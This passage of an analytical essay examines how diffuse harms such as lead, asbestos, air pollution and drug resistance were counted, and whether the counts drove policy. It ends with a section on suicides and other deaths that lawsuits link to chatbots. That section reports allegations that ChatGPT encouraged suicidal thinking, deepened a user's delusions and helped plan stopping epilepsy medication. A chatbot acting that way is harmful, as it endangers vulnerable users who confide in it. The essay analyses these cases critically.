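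Such estimates are also hard to compare over time. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), GRAM's first global study, put attributable deaths in 2019 at 1.27 million. The project later revised that figure to 1.20 million after adding new data and changing its models. CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Reports* gave at least 23,000 deaths a year in the United States in 2013, nearly 44,000 in 2019 and 50,800 in 2026. CDC warns against comparing the latest figure with the earlier ones because it changed its methods and data. The 50,800 also includes deaths from *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotic use encourages but that typically isn't drug-resistant. Without those deaths, the figure is a little over 39,000, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026). A modelled count can show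 a trend only if the modellers re-estimate every year in the series with the same method, as GRAM does.

### Records of exposure

A hospital can test for resistance while the patient is still ill, but lead, radiation and asbestos can take years or decades to cause visible harm. Researchers therefore need to know who was exposed long before anyone falls ill. They have obtained that information in three ways.

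Researchers measure lead exposure by testing people's blood. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which tests a representative sample of the population, found that the typical blood lead level in children aged one to five fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 1 in the 2010s. Such a survey can measure exposure across a country, including among people who don't know they are exposed. But half of the lead in a person's blood leaves it within about a month, so one test provides little evidence of exposure five years earlier. To study lead's effects on children, researchers have therefore tested the same children repeatedly as they grew up. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven such studies, covering 1,333 children, and found that an increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9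 IQ points.

Nuclear workers wear badges that record their radiation dose as they receive it, and employers can add up the readings over each worker's career. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported that, among 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% for each gray of radiation, a very large dose. For workers with a career total of 0.02 gray, the rate would be about 1% higher than with no exposure. If one of them died of solid cancer, the probability that radiation caused it would also be about 1%. Radiation would therefore have caused about 100 of every 10,000 such deaths, but the badge readings could not show which ones.

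Asbestos workers had no badges, so investigators reconstruct their exposure by asking where they worked, for how long and at what task, and then matching the answers to dust measurements from similar workplaces. The usual unit is the *fibre-year*, and ten years in air with 2.5 asbestos fibres per millilitre makes 25 fibre-years. Experts who met in Helsinki in 1997 estimated that this amount roughly doubles the risk of lung cancer, and Germany uses it as a threshold for compensation. The threshold follows from the formula for an individual, which gives a probability of causation of one half at a relative risk of 2. Memories fade and dust measurements are often missing, so the calculation is much rougher than a radiation record.

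### Signature diseases

Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and colleagues described 33 cases from South Africa, mostly from a region with asbestos mines. All but one of the patients had probably been exposed to asbestos. Mesothelioma is a *signature disease*, meaning that other causes produce it so rarely that a diagnosis is itself evidence of the cause, and 33 cases were enough to raise the alarm. Officials can estimate how many people asbestos has killed in this way by counting death certificates that mention mesothelioma, which number a little over 2,200 a year in Britain.

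Unlike mesothelioma, lung cancer is mostly caused by smoking. Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimates that asbestos causes about as many deaths from lung cancer as from mesothelioma. But these are scattered among more than 30,000 lung cancer deaths a year, and in most cases a pathologist can't tell which ones asbestos caused. Researchers have to calculate the number from a relative risk and an estimate of exposure.

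The two causes of lung cancer also interact. In 1979 E. Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared American insulation workers with other men.

| Exposure | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11 |
| Asbestos only | 58 |
| Smoking only | 123 |
| Both | 602 |

Among men with both exposures, removing asbestos would have cut the death rate from 602 to 123, a fall of 80%, and removing tobacco would have cut it to 58, a fall of 90%. These shares add up to 170% because many of the deaths needed both causes. Adding attributable fractions for different causes can therefore count the same death twice. It also means that lawyers for an asbestos company and a tobacco company can each blame the other's product and cite accurate figures.

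### A loss that nobody notices

Lead caused no signature disease at the levels most children encountered. Its main effect on them was a slight loss of intelligence, and many other things influence a child's test score.

IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 2.3% of people score below 70, which is two standard deviations under the mean and a traditional threshold for intellectual disability. If lead lowers every child's score by five points, the mean falls to 95, and 70 is only 1.67 standard deviations below it. The share of children who score below 70 then rises to 4.8%.

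In a city with 100,000 children, that raises the number below the threshold from about 2,300 to 4,800 and lowers the number above 130 from about 2,300 to 1,000. Yet no parent would notice, because a child who would have scored 103 scores 98, and a child's score can vary that much from one day to another. Even the parents of a child who scores 68 cannot know that the score would have been 73.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that every child loses the same amount. It also depends on a baseline, and publishers periodically reset IQ tests so that the average is 100 again. If all children had lost five points since the last revision, the next one would hide the loss unless somebody also scored the children against the old standard. Researchers could detect the effect of lead because some children had much more of it in their blood than others. If every child had the same level,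 comparing them would not have shown the effect.

### Death tolls from models

Researchers can use the attributable fraction to estimate deaths from a cause that almost never appears on a death certificate. The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes about seven million deaths a year to air pollution. In 2020 a London coroner became the first in Britain to rule that air pollution had contributed to a person's death, that of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old girl with severe asthma.

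The figure depends on studies that follow people in places with different levels of air pollution. In one of the best known, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found in 1993 that the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the cleanest. Later studies covered many more people and a wider range of pollution. Modellers combine the relative risks from these studies with pollution maps to estimate the fraction of deaths in each country attributable to pollution, then multiply that fraction by the country's recorded or estimated deaths.

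The main criticism of such figures is that they look like counts of people but are model outputs. Small differences in the assumed relative risk can change the estimate by millions of deaths. In 2018 Richard Burnett and colleagues used a new curve for the risk at each level of outdoor particle pollution and estimated 8.9 million deaths worldwide for 2015, more than double the figure from the curve then in standard use.

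Counting deaths can also mislead, because everyone dies eventually and pollution brings deaths forward. A committee that advises the UK government on air pollution estimated in 2010 that people in Britain lost 340,000 years of life to fine particles in 2008, equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths. But it thought that pollution could have contributed to as many as 200,000 deaths, with an average loss of about two years each. The same data fit a large loss for a few people or a small loss for many. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the 1980s why the standard formulas cannot settle which is right. The formulas measure the excess of deaths over a period, so they miss people whom the exposure harmed but who would have died within that period anyway. For the same reason, the one-third probability in the hospital example is strictly a minimum.

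Loneliness is a harder case because no instrument measures it. WHO's Commission on Social Connection estimated in 2025 that about one person in six is lonely and that loneliness accounts for some 871,000 deaths a year, which is about 1.5% of deaths worldwide. As a rough check, with p at one sixth, the formula gives 1.5% when the relative risk is only 1.09. A true relative risk of 1.18 would nearly double the toll, and a relative risk of 1 would reduce it to zero.

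The answer therefore depends on whether loneliness itself shortens lives. People who are ill or poor are more likely to be lonely, and also more likely to die. Marko Elovainio and colleagues examined this in 2017 with data on 466,901 British adults. Lonely people had a 38% higher death rate after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and chronic disease. When the researchers also adjusted for income, habits, depression and general health, the difference disappeared. This could mean that loneliness itself kills nobody. But loneliness may well cause depression, heavy drinking and poor health, in which case adjusting for them removes the harm the researchers were looking for. Researchers cannot tell from statistics alone which adjustment is right. They need to know whether the loneliness or the other problems came first, and preferably to run an experiment that makes people less lonely and follows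 them for years.

The estimate for loneliness is therefore much weaker than the one for air pollution, where laboratory studies also show how particles damage the heart and lungs. Still, WHO could produce a figure because researchers had a questionnaire, a representative sample and a measured link to mortality. Without that link, the method gives no death toll, however serious the harm, so it can leave out a great deal. For example, WHO attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead, mainly from heart disease and strokes in adults, but that number doesn't reflect the IQ points that children lost.

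## Did counting bring action?

These methods were flawed, but they gave governments numbers they could act on. Premise 1 is that governments acted because of such numbers. This could mean that counts were *necessary* (governments would not have acted without them), that they were *sufficient* (a count was enough to bring action), or that they *helped* (they made action more likely, earlier or stronger).

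If the mayor slips on the stone in the market square and the council roughens it the following week, the council didn't need the hospital's figures on falls. If the council learns that the stone causes 30 extra falls a year but leaves it alone because masons are expensive, the figures weren't enough. If one councillor changes her mind after reading them and a motion to roughen the stone passes by one vote, the figures helped.

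### Counts that governments had for years

US officials counted overdose deaths throughout the rise that began in 1999, and they soon identified a cause. In 2006, Leonard Paulozzi and colleagues at CDC reported that death certificates naming a prescription opioid rose 91% between 1999 and 2002. By 2002, these drugs appeared on more certificates than heroin or cocaine did.

| Year | Overdose deaths | Event that year |
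|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 16,849 | The United States begins coding deaths with ICD-10 |
| 2006 | 34,425 | CDC researchers publish the rise in prescription opioid deaths |
| 2011 | 41,340 | The White House publishes a plan against prescription drug abuse |
| 2016 | 63,632 | CDC urges doctors to prescribe opioids cautiously, and Congress authorises $1 billion for state opioid programmes |
| 2017 | 70,237 | The health department declares a public health emergency |

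The emergency declaration that Hargan (2017), then acting health secretary, signed on 26 October is one sentence long and mentions no number of deaths. President Trump announced it without new funds, as Santhanam (2017) reported in *Donald Trump declares opioid crisis a public health emergency*. The declaration let agencies redirect money they already had. *President Trump Declares Public Health Emergency* says it made $57,000 available, or about 90 cents for each person who had died of an overdose the year before. The department had to keep renewing the declaration, and Azar (2018), the next health secretary, signed the fourth renewal within a year.

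The count that officials quoted was also out of date. WXYZ's *HHS follows Trump in declaring health emergency* gives CDC's figure of more than 140 overdose deaths a day, which matches the total for 2015. The average for 2017 turned out to be 192 a day. CDC's provisional counts had a six-month delay until 2022, which CDC has since shortened.

Governments did not wait the full 18 years between 1999 and 2017 to act. Federal agencies had taken smaller steps before the declaration, and around 2011 Florida closed many clinics that sold opioid prescriptions for cash. Still, annual deaths had nearly quadrupled by the time Congress authorised the billion dollars, so an accurate count of deaths from a known cause was not enough to bring prompt action.

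In December 2014, a review that the British government had commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill estimated that drug resistance was killing 700,000 people a year worldwide and warned that the toll could reach 10 million by 2050. In September 2016, UN member states promised in a political declaration to write national action plans, but they set no target for deaths or antibiotic use. By the time they met again in 2024, 178 countries had written plans, but only 11% of countries had given theirs a dedicated budget.

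The 2024 declaration is more specific. It aims to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million in 2019. It also wants at least 60% of countries to have funded plans, and at least 70% of the antibiotics used in human medicine to come from a group that WHO considers less likely to promote resistance. On farming, negotiators dropped a proposed 30% cut in antimicrobial use and promised to reduce it "meaningfully". The baseline comes from GRAM's first global study, so the modellers' work gave governments a way to state a target, though the declaration doesn't bind them to meet it.

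The record since then is poor. In July 2025 the British government decided to end the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories in poorer countries to monitor resistance. That October, WHO reported that resistance had risen between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug it tracked. Those years are too early to judge the 2024 declaration, but they cover most of the period since the first one. GRAM's newer estimate of 4.71 million deaths for 2021 comes from a revised model, so it is not evidence of progress, even though it is 5% below the baseline, halfway to the target.

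### Action without a body count

In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. That ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer, but nobody could name a person who had skin cancer because of CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, but researchers had not yet established that CFCs were the cause, and the negotiators largely set the finding aside. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the parties had acted on a scientific theory before anyone had measured any damage.

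The governments that agreed to the Montreal Protocol did have projections. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how far CFC use would grow, how much ozone that would destroy, how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and how many skin cancers would follow. It projected that, without controls, there would be more than 150 million extra cases among Americans then alive or born by 2075, and more than 3 million deaths. The protocol shows that governments can act before anybody has counted the victims, although they may still need some estimate of the harm. The cost of acting also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had backed international limits in 1986, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes.

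Australia acted with less agreement about the harm. In November 2024 its parliament set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce it. Governments had plenty of figures on distress and self-harm among teenagers, but researchers disagreed about how much of it to attribute to social media. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a best-selling book that smartphones and social media had caused much of the rise in mental illness among young people. But a committee of the US National Academies had concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. More than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter in October 2024 calling an age ban too blunt an instrument.

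Parliament passed the law anyway, after a campaign that included bereaved parents. It came into force on 10 December 2025. The first official result, a month later, was that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance, and it will take much longer to find out whether children are better off.

### Leaded petrol

The best evidence that a measurement changed policy comes from leaded petrol in the United States, although the first limits came before the measurement. Doctors had known for decades that lead was poisonous. Bellinger and Bellinger give several reasons why action was slow. The idea of a disease without symptoms was new. Most poisoned children came from families with little money or political power, and others tended to blame those families. Controlling lead would also have interfered with other goals.

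EPA issued its first health-based limits on lead in petrol in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted the limits as young employees, recall that the evidence was weak. Critics attacked the equation EPA had first used to link lead in the air to lead in blood, so the agency dropped its target for air and relied more on studies of contaminated dirt and dust near roads. The federal health department opposed the rule, and its secretary wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. EPA also wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust.

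EPA conceded that it had not quantified the benefits of the 1973 limits (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, 2005). Lead additive manufacturers argued in court that the agency had to prove actual harm, but in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that a significant risk was enough.

The measurements came after the first limits on petrol lead. During the 1976–1980 round of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, average blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the decline in petrol lead. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the limits made this discovery possible, because researchers could see the relationship only once petrol lead had begun to fall.

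The data may have influenced a president even before the survey ended. In 1979 Jimmy Carter was considering halting the reductions in petrol lead, because refiners get slightly less petrol from a barrel of oil when they use less lead. According to Mother Jones' *A Little Bit of Chart History for Wednesday* (2017), the EPA statistician Barry Nussbaum had drawn a chart of petrol lead alongside blood lead in black and Hispanic children. Carter saw how high the children's levels were, said he did not want a policy that would particularly harm these groups, and let the reductions continue. Nussbaum doubts that a single line for all children would have had the same effect. The story is Nussbaum's recollection of his own chart nearly four decades later, so it is weak evidence by itself. The EPA had also misread part of the chart, attributing the summer peaks in blood lead to extra driving when they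 came from lead in dry soil that the wind stirred up.

The Reagan administration proposed relaxing the limits on lead in petrol in 1982, but EPA tightened them instead. Ackerman and colleagues attribute the reversal to a public outcry. Bridbord and Hanson give major credit to the EPA analyst Joel Schwartz, who had studied the link between petrol and blood lead. Both explanations could be right.

*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), is the fullest record of how EPA used the data. It is the agency's analysis of the next set of limits, which cut the permitted lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. To rule out coincidence, the analysts checked that the relationship between petrol lead and blood lead still held after they adjusted for income, diet and other sources of lead. They also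 cited experiments in which researchers had altered the isotopes in petrol lead so they could recognise it in people's blood. Petrol appeared to account for about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

They then estimated that the new limit would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986. The estimate depended heavily on the case definition. CDC had recently lowered its threshold for follow-up testing from 30 micrograms to 25, and at the old threshold the estimate was only 52,000. EPA cited the new threshold, along with evidence that refineries could comply sooner than expected, when it decided to add the interim limit for July 1985. This is direct evidence that a measurement affected the timing of a rule.

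The analysts also used two new studies linking blood lead to blood pressure to estimate that the rule would prevent 5,160 deaths in 1986 among white men aged 40 to 59. EPA did not rely on this figure, because other scientists had had too little time to review the studies. When it announced the limits, it asked for more information on the link. EPA based the rule on the lead in children's blood, without claiming that the rule would save any lives.

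But the blood data mattered less than it may seem. Schwartz and colleagues valued the benefit to the 172,000 children at about $600 million, or $3,500 per child saved on medical care and extra teaching. The rule would cost refiners $608 million. The analysts expected a further $1.3 billion in benefits from cheaper car maintenance, better fuel economy and less pollution of other kinds, so on their figures the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had harmed nobody.

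EPA emphasized children when presenting the rule to the public. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) printed the 172,000 figure above its main article on the rule. The blood data probably made the limits easier to defend and helped bring them in sooner, but EPA might have tightened them anyway.

### Why governments act on some numbers

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in 1984, after interviews with 247 people in and around the US government. Officials watch indicators, such as routine figures on deaths or prices, mainly for signs of change. The condition an indicator measures becomes a problem only when people decide that somebody should do something about it. Even then, a government is unlikely to act unless a workable proposal is available and the politics are favourable at the same time.

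Leaded petrol in 1985 fits Kingdon's account well. The blood survey had defined a problem, and refineries could meet the new limit with the equipment they already had. EPA also needed to restore its reputation after its administrator resigned in 1983 during a scandal over toxic waste. But a critic can object that the account is too easy to fit to events afterwards. It would be more useful if it could be used to predict which count would lead to action.

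Thomas Birkland studied what he called *focusing events*, including oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. Diffuse harm has almost none of these features. The 63,632 overdose deaths of 2016 happened across the country, and officials didn't have the final total until the following year. A single well-publicised death can be a focusing event, as the recent laws on chatbots suggest, even when nobody knows how many similar deaths have occurred.

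In 2020 Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard described the opposite case, the *creeping crisis*. A threat builds over a long time, smaller incidents warn of it, public attention comes and goes, and the authorities do too little. On this account, officials often have the information they need but no deadline for using it. A later book on creeping crises by Boin and colleagues uses drug resistance as an example. A new estimate of deaths can bring attention back for a while, as GRAM's perhaps did before the 2024 declaration, but it doesn't create a deadline.

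Another explanation is that people respond less to statistics than to a person they can identify. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation with a hospital that will deteriorate without a new tax. He observed that strangers will send money for the girl, but few will be upset by a slight rise in preventable deaths. The hospital's future patients are *statistical lives*, meaning that some of them will die but nobody knows which.

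Researchers later called this the identifiable victim effect. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes. One is that people respond to the proportion of a group that is harmed. Ten deaths seem a disaster in a village of 200 but negligible among several million people. A girl who needs an operation is a group of one, so the proportion is 100%. If this is right, comparing the number of victims with the size of the population makes a harm easier to measure but also easier to ignore.

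The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In the first, an experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre and paid each of them five one-dollar bills for completing a survey. Each person then read a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, while others showed a photograph of one girl and described her. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

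Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In that half, donations averaged $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because people gave less to the girl. In another experiment, a letter that combined a girl's story with the statistics raised $1.43 per person, compared with $2.38 for her story alone. This suggests that campaigners could raise less money if they add a death count to a victim's story.

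Later studies cast serious doubt on these findings. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, in which Maier and colleagues found no effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a similar 2005 experiment online with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people gave more to a single identified victim. A 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had found a small average effect across many studies, with a correlation of about 0.05. When Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

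People may still behave differently with cash in their hands than they do online, and none of these experiments tested ministers or regulators. But the experiments no longer give much support to the idea that governments neglect diffuse harm because people care less about statistical victims. Kingdon's and Boin's explanations don't depend on that idea and fit the delays over opioids and resistance at least as well, though they rest on case histories, which can be interpreted in more than one way.

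### The version that survives

The evidence supports only a weaker version of premise 1, that counts helped. Leaded petrol is the best example, though the measurements seem to have done more to defend and tighten the limits than to start them. The measurements were useful because the EPA already had the legal power to act and refiners had another way to make petrol. In contrast, the UN had no power to enforce a target on antibiotic resistance, and there was no ready substitute for antibiotics.

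Even this version is hard to test. A fair test would compare counted harms with similar uncounted ones, but uncounted harms that governments ignored leave few records. Governments eventually acted in every case here, so these cases may understate how much difference a count makes.

This weakens the argument that governments will not act on AI harms without a count. A legislature can restrict a product while researchers are still arguing about the harm, as Australia's did. But if a later government wants to repeal the restriction, those defending it will be in a weaker position than EPA's analysts were in the 1980s, when they could point to a national survey showing that blood lead had fallen.

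## Deaths linked to chatbots: the AI harm closest to a body count

American states are now regulating chatbots much as Australia regulated social media, after several well-publicised deaths and without an agreed estimate of the harm. A suicide that follows long conversations with a chatbot is more like the roofer's overdose than any other harm people attribute to AI. It has a date and a death certificate, and a company may have a record of every word of the conversations. But no official code links such a death to a chatbot, and that record belongs to the company the family may want to sue.

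### Allegations and findings

In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed what appears to be the first US wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, along with its founders and Google. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her suit and those of several other families. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

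Most later suits concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued in August 2025, and the following February San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated their case with 11 others. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits are still at an early stage, and the plaintiffs' lawyers settled who would lead them only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a design defect caused the harm, even if OpenAI was not careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which that stricter rule does not apply.

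As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a death. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over two deaths, which only lets the case continue (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

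States have sued too. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI and by Florida against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of claiming without foundation that ChatGPT was safe. A state can generally win such a claim by showing that the company misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The eight states also allege two diffuse harms, namely that ChatGPT harms critical thinking and that OpenAI designed it to build dependency.

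### Who belongs in the count

The suits can't be used as a death count because not all of them concern a death. Seven plaintiffs or families asked the San Francisco court to coordinate their cases. Four of those cases concern someone who died, and the other three plaintiffs are alive.

A case definition would have to settle which deaths to count, and some are hard to classify. Fortune (2025) reports that Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, was killed by her son, who then killed himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Families of the victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, accuse OpenAI of aiding the attacker.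 They also allege that public-relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the attacker's account. OpenAI disputes that description of its decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The simplest definition would cover suicides among chatbot users in the United States. It would leave out most of these deaths.

| Death in the lawsuit | Did the person who died use the chatbot? | Would the simple definition include it? |
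|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, California | Yes | Yes |
| Suzanne Adams, Connecticut | No, her son did | No, though it would include her son |
| Woman with epilepsy | Yes | No, because it was not a suicide |
| Victims in Tumbler Ridge | No, the attacker did | No |
| Mathias Habib, aged 15, Lebanon | Yes | No, because he lived abroad |

A wider definition could cover any death to which a chatbot contributed. But somebody would then have to judge the chatbot's contribution to each death, as the investigators in London did for drug resistance, and would need access to the conversations.

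### What the official record leaves out

When a medical examiner rules a death a suicide, the underlying-cause code describes the means. ICD-10 has no code for a chatbot's part in a suicide, just as it has none for a preceding divorce or debt. The codes used to count overdose deaths therefore cannot produce a national total of chatbot-linked suicides.

The United States does record the circumstances of violent deaths, through the National Violent Death Reporting System, which CDC runs with the states. Its staff combine death certificates with reports from police and from coroners or medical examiners. They code circumstances such as depression, a break-up or the loss of a job, and write a short narrative of each death. If a detective read the dead person's phone and mentioned ChatGPT in the report, it could appear in the narrative. But the standard circumstances do not seem to include chatbots,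 and CDC does not appear to publish a count of narratives that mention them. Researchers could search the text, but a rising number of mentions might only mean that more detectives had started to look.

A coroner can also describe an influence in words. In 2022 an English coroner concluded that Molly Russell, a 14-year-old girl, had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". A coroner could reach a similar conclusion about a chatbot, but it would contribute to a statistic only if other coroners asked the same question and recorded the answer in the same way.

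### A chat log and a toxicology report

A chat log is in some ways better evidence of exposure than a blood test. The roofer's blood showed that he had taken fentanyl shortly before he died, but not how often he had taken it in the year before. A chat log can show when a person first mentioned suicide, how many hours they spent in conversation, and what the chatbot wrote back each time. Like a nuclear worker's radiation badge, it records exposure over time, but it also records what the exposure consisted of.

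But a chat log is harder to obtain than a blood test, which a medical examiner can order without a drug dealer's cooperation. Chat logs are on the user's device, if nobody has deleted them, and on the servers of a company that may become the defendant. Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, said that Lebanese investigators examined his son's devices but left the family without information for three months, according to The San Francisco Focal. The company may also have analysed the conversations already. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the Raine family's complaint accuses OpenAI of documenting the themes of Adam's conversations without stopping them.

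Causation is much easier to establish from toxicology than from chat logs. Pharmacologists know how fentanyl stops a person's breathing and roughly how much it takes, so a high concentration in the blood is strong evidence of what killed someone. There is no comparable knowledge of how a chatbot's reply affects the person reading it, and one person may ignore a reply that another takes to heart. Someone may also talk to a chatbot because they are already considering suicide, in which case the long conversation is a result of the danger as well as a possible cause of it.

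The log may help with that problem because it can show whether suicidal thoughts came before the chatbot's worst replies. If a user mentions a plan in the first message, the chatbot did not give them the idea, though it may still have made matters worse or missed a chance to help. If the thoughts appear only after weeks of dark replies, the case against the chatbot is stronger, but the log still leaves out what happened at school, work or home.

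Certifiers of overdose deaths get around a similar difficulty by listing every drug found above trace levels. Listing every chatbot a person had used would be useless, because chatbots would soon appear on a large share of all death certificates. About half of American adults now use them, according to a 2026 Pew survey that JCOTS cites.

### The deaths to expect anyway

In recent years about 49,000 people a year have died by suicide in the United States, or roughly 14 in every 100,000. A memorandum from the plaintiffs' lawyers in the San Francisco Superior Court file puts ChatGPT's weekly users in the country at 67.7 million in August 2025. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, and its users were like everyone else, the number of suicides among them would be:

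**67,700,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500 a year**

That is about 180 a week, or 26 a day. If each of the 33 coordinated suits concerned a different American user's suicide, they would equal the number of such suicides expected in about 30 hours.

The baseline is approximate because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population. The national rate includes small children, who almost never die by suicide and do not use ChatGPT, so the rate among users may be higher. Teenagers have a lower rate than adults, which lowers the rate among users. People who go to a chatbot because they are in distress have a much higher rate. Even with these differences, thousands of people who use ChatGPT would die by suicide each year if it were harmless.

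If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 5%, there would be about 475 more or fewer deaths a year. It would be very hard to tell which had happened from national totals, because they varied by more than that even before ChatGPT existed. US suicides fell by about 1,500 in 2020 and rose by about 2,200 in 2021.

The lawsuits could not show whether ChatGPT causes more suicides than it prevents. Even if it prevented more, some people would still die after it gave them terrible answers, and their families could sue, while the suicides it prevented would lead to no lawsuits. A short list of suits would not show that ChatGPT was safe, because a family has to find the conversations, suspect a connection and persuade a lawyer to take the case, and many parents may never see what their child wrote.

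J. C. Wagner's 33 cases of mesothelioma could raise the alarm about asbestos because the disease rarely has any other cause. Thirty-three lawsuits against chatbot makers are much weaker evidence of extra deaths, because suicide has many other causes and thousands of suicides would happen anyway. The lawsuits may still be good evidence of a fault in a chatbot. If a log shows a chatbot encouraging a teenager who has described a suicide plan, its maker should fix the fault without waiting for an estimate of extra deaths.

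To estimate the excess, researchers would need to compare people at similar risk. For example, they might compare 100,000 users who showed signs of distress to an older model with 100,000 who showed the same signs to a newer one. If the groups were otherwise alike, and 300 people in the first group and 240 in the second died by suicide within a year, the older model's replies would account for 60 of the 300 deaths. That would show that the newer model was safer, but showing that either was better than no chatbot would require a similar group who did not use one. Either study would also have to link chat logs, which companies hold, to death certificates, which state offices hold. No published study appears to have done this.

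### What OpenAI has disclosed

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. No outsider could have produced this estimate. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The same share of its 67.7 million American users is about 100,000.

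The figure counts people in distress and does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped. According to a government survey, several million American adults make a suicide plan each year, and some of them very likely mention it to a chatbot.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The attachment figure is unusual because it measures something close to dependence, a diffuse harm. But OpenAI defined the cases, built the system that identifies them and holds the conversations, so the figures lack the independent recording that makes counts of overdose deaths credible. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

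OpenAI also released test results. With advice from more than 170 clinicians, it defined desired and undesired replies to conversations about suicide and self-harm, then graded its models on difficult examples. The October version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is uncertain which replies should count as acceptable.

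### From a dozen reports to four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues used these disclosures to make what is probably the most ambitious estimate of this harm so far. They estimated how many conversations involved an American user seeking support and a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, but did not try to count deaths.

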